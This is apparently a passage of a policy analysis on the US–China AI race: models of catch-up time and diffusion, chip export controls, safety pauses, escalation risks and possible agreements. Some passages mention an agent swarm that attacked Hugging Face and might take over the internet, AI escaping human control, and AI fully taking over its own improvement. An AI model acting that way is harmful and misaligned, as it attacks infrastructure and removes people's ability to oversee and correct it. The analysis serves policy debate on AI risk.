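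In the constant-speed version of the model, for small changes, cutting the follower's own research by 1 per cent adds 1 per cent of the lag to the catch-up time, and cutting the diffusion rate by 1 per cent adds 1 per cent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the follower did most of its own research and could catch up in 7.6 months, the cut in research would still add about 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion would add less than 0.2.

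The lag responds more slowly. Suppose the leader gains one point a month, so that the gap in points equals the lag in months. After a policy changes the follower's own research a or the diffusion rate δ, the gap moves from its old level G₀ towards a new resting level, G* = (1 − a)/δ. After t months it is

G* + (G₀ − G*) × e^(−δt).

The table applies this formula to a follower that starts six months behind and gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion.

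| Policy | Catch-up time when the policy starts | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Own research halved | 16.4 months | 6.7 months |
| Diffusion rate halved | 16.3 months | 10.8 months |
| Both halved | 24.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Diffusion ended | 29.5 months | 25.1 months |

On these assumptions, the United States could have a 12-month lead by the end of 2028 if it halved both the diffusion rate and China's own research. For a 24-month lead, it would have to stop nearly all copying. Slowing China's own research would barely change the lead, because a follower that falls further behind has more to copy. But it would allow a longer pause, because China would have less and less to copy during a pause and would depend more on its own research.

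If diffusion supplies only 41 per cent of China's progress, halving either one adds about three and a half months to the lag in two years. Ending all copying would then bring the lag to only about 16 months.

The 29.5-month figure is an upper limit, since no government could keep every useful paper, model output and former employee from reaching a rival. It also assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up. If that research doubled in speed every year, catching up without diffusion would take about 17 months.

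Anthropic's range looks more reachable when judged by compute. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. Most estimates put the American advantage somewhat below tenfold, but the actual lead is only about seven months. Anthropic hopes to recover the part of the shortfall that comes from copying, but a ban on distillation would not stop efficient engineering in China.

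### What chip controls have achieved

Chip controls have left Chinese companies short of compute. Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese companies who call this shortage a main constraint. One said that supplying the companies with controlled American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but they are also contradicting Chinese officials, who tend to call the controls futile.

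The controls have not yet produced a wide lead. The United States introduced the first broad ones in October 2022, but China's lag has since shrunk to around half a year. Anthropic blames smuggling, rented chips and distillation. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the strategy hard to test, because supporters can attribute any short lead to poor enforcement. Critics also cannot conclude from the short lag that the controls failed, because China might have caught up completely without them.

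Better enforcement against smuggling would probably help less than one might expect from the number of smuggled chips. These chips make up about a third of China's compute. Under Gan's square-root rule, losing all of them would slow China's own research by 18 per cent. In the example above, that adds a little over a month to the catch-up time but only about eight days to the lag after two years. If diffusion supplies 41 per cent of China's progress, the lag instead grows by a little over a month. The effect could be larger if Chinese companies also need those chips for copying, since distillation takes compute too.

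Critics of export controls worry that chip scarcity makes Chinese companies more efficient and pushes China to build its own chips. Anthropic replies that China began its largest chip programmes before the controls, and that companies need compute to discover better algorithms. The timing of those programmes shows that the controls did not create China's ambition to build its own chips, though they may have increased it. China has ordered few of the Nvidia chips that the controls permit, which suggests that it now values self-sufficiency more than some extra compute.

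The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a broader criticism. It traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of steering AI through the supply of chips, and says that many American policymakers think only one country can win the competition.

The restrictions of November 2026 are the closest the United States has come to Anthropic's programme, but the nine-month lag they might produce is shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

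### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

A lead reduces the danger mainly if the leader slows down while it lasts. In Gan's simulation, removing the follower altogether would lower the risk of catastrophe only from 80 to 75 per cent if the leader still developed AI at full speed.

A 12-month pause with safety research lowers the risk much more, to 29 per cent. If the leader has also widened its lead by halving the diffusion rate, the same pause lowers the risk to 25 per cent, and a pause of 15.2 months, the longest the leader could then take, lowers it to 18 per cent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes.

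Competition between American companies makes them less likely to use a lead this way. In Anthropic's better version of 2028, the few companies that lead the world are all American. A company two months ahead of an American competitor would have much the same reason to hurry whether China was six months behind or 24. Arbel and Tokson note that the leading companies already change places on the leaderboards every month.

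The United States had a long lead in early 2024, when Chinese models were more than a year behind, but American companies kept building stronger models. This is weak evidence about what they would do with such a lead today, because models then were less dangerous and less useful for safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He writes that current models offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

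American officials mostly treat the lead as something to protect. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Neither official has said how long a lead the country would need before it could give up some of it by slowing down.

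A government could solve the problem by making all its companies slow down together. Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says they would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that some frontier companies do not support pacing, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law to stop the others from coordinating.

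Bauschard (2026), a writer on education and AI, says in the critical essay *The Race to What?* that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead. Amodei also believes that an extra year or two for alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. The present lead of about seven months is too short for that, so his plan needs either a wider lead or China's cooperation.

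A wider lead may come too late. In the example above, the United States would need two years to build a 12-month lead even if it halved both diffusion and China's own research. Yet Amodei feared in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. If he is right, companies will have to slow down long before their lead has grown much.

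### How much a temporary lead is worth

Law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that a short-lived lead does not justify weaker safety rules. Unlike the space race, which ended with the Moon landing, competition in AI has no set end point. AI methods also spread quickly, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too, as OpenAI's first reasoning model did for DeepSeek. Arbel and Tokson think a lead is worth having and that policymakers can protect it, but they want governments to weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules, as they do for medicines or cars.

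Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, so its disagreement with Arbel and Tokson is about what a country could do with a lead of a year or two. Arbel and Tokson think a military lead would last only if the leader used it to disable or subjugate its rival, and that doing so would be a moral and strategic disaster. Anthropic thinks democracies could use the time to strengthen their defences and set the rules for AI as AI transforms the economy.

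Some technological leads do last. The professors point to stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because the knowledge is embedded in factories and experienced staff. This supports controls on chip-making equipment more than attempts to keep AI methods secret.

AI that improves itself could also make a lead last, because the leader's models would help build better ones. In May 2026 Arbel and Tokson doubted that this would happen, since technologies usually bring diminishing returns and progress would run into shortages of hardware and electricity. By September Amodei was reporting that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. Faster progress favours the country with the most compute, but it also gives the leader less time to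 notice that something has gone wrong.

Testing and reporting rules delay a developer by only days, so even one with a seven-month lead can follow them and stay ahead. A long pause is much harder to reconcile with keeping a lead.

### A rival that expects to lose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A country races because it believes superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming military power. If its rival believes the same, the rival has a strong reason to stop it by sabotage or war before it succeeds.

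Bauschard describes what this could mean for China. A 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort. An overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Chip controls could add to this danger, because the less China can buy from Taiwan's chip factories, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them.

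In Gan's agreement game, a race is worth 1.0 to a country with an even chance of winning, but only 0.28 if its chance falls to 20 per cent. A country in that weaker position has more reason to accept a deal on poor terms, as Anthropic hopes, but also more reason to consider an attack.

Supporters of a wide lead can reply that China would still have nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable them, since many Chinese systems are not connected to networks. If Chinese leaders share this doubt, they have less to fear from second place and less reason to start a war, though the danger is greater if they are unsure. A lead that grows slowly through export controls also offers no obvious moment to strike, unlike a sudden breakthrough. A close race could provoke an attack too, since both sides would fear losing at the last minute.

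Even if nobody attacked the winner, it might lose control of the AI it had built. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, calls the entente strategy a delusion for this reason. Bauschard finds a related contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that AI will keep obeying governments.

In November, Amodei (2026) replied to such doubts in general terms, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Nobody knows whether 12 to 24 months would be enough to learn how to build it safely.

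Tegmark's alternative also has a gap. It relies on the United States and China each setting binding safety standards at home because neither wants to lose control of its own AI. If the Chinese government trusted its companies too much, American standards alone would not remove the danger.

### Whether a lead helps or hinders an agreement

A longer lead would make an agreement easier to enforce, because a country that cheated would need more time to catch up. At Gan's prices, an agreement can start only if catching up would take at least 6.9 months. A follower that copies nothing and has as much compute as the leader must be at least 11.6 months behind for catching up to take that long. The minimum is 7.3 months with half the leader's compute and 4.9 months with a quarter.

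Under Gan's formula, a wider lead could also make an agreement last longer. If the follower copies nothing and has a quarter of the leader's compute, cooperation remains worthwhile for about three months with an initial lead of six months, about a year with a lead of 12 months, and about 19 months with a lead of 24 months.

But the follower may also be more tempted to cheat if the leader expects a larger share of the benefits. In Gan's main example, the countries expect equal shares of control both in a race and under the agreement, and cooperation lasts until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 per cent, cooperation lasts until month 10.8, and at 60 per cent only until month 2.9. The follower would still gain as much from cheating successfully but would gain less from cooperating, so deterring it takes more monitoring, while the follower is willing to pay for less.

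Gan varies the two effects separately, so the model does not show which would be stronger, but a rough comparison is possible. When the leader's share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the catch-up time needed for an agreement rises by 4.3 months. Halving diffusion adds only 2.9 months to the actual catch-up time at first, so a policy that had both effects would initially make an agreement harder.

The leader could avoid much of this problem by offering its rival more than the rival would expect to win in a race. Suppose the leader expects 60 per cent in a race but offers an even split under the agreement. With Gan's other numbers, cooperation then lasts until about month 17 instead of month 2.9. If the leader expected 80 per cent, an even split would fail because the leader would gain too little from keeping the agreement.

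A leader that insists on keeping its whole advantage may therefore get no agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI development to win a mutual deal. In that plan, restrictions are something to trade for China's cooperation, and they would be much less useful as a bargaining tool if the United States intended to keep them whatever China did.

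China objected to this part of Amodei's September plan, in which he asked Washington to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called his essay proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the eventual need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

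Leicht and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, report that China's foreign ministry dismissed calls for pacing as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this probably reflects current relations with Washington more than a permanent position, and that China may reconsider if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The United States might be able to slow its research without giving up its main advantage. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026, published by Forethought) argues that this advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a few months' lead in research matters less. As AI takes over more research, the speed of research depends more on compute, so a country with more compute could slow down and accelerate again later. Chip controls would then make a slowdown safer for the United States. Parrack also considers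 how this could go wrong, for example if China pooled its compute while American companies could not, or if the export controls failed.

Because the United States could use the same chips to break an agreement, Chinese negotiators would probably ask for limits on American compute or inspections of American data centres.

### Anthropic's later position

Since September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has supported both a wide lead and coordinated pacing. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Next, democratic countries and their companies would coordinate on safety and speed, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in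 that order.

In November, Amodei proposed American legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He admitted that Anthropic's lead helps it raise safety standards elsewhere but also "accelerates the field".

The November essay still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It supported coordinating with China on safety, but without relaxing export controls. On 7 December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause in frontier development if it included a verifiable freeze in China. The two statements are compatible if Amodei would welcome such a freeze but doubts that anyone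 can achieve it.

Amodei's position on the need for verification and Chinese participation is therefore close to that of supporters of an agreement. They still differ over chip controls. Amodei wants to keep the controls while the governments negotiate, but supporters of an agreement may need to offer China supervised access to chips in exchange for signing.
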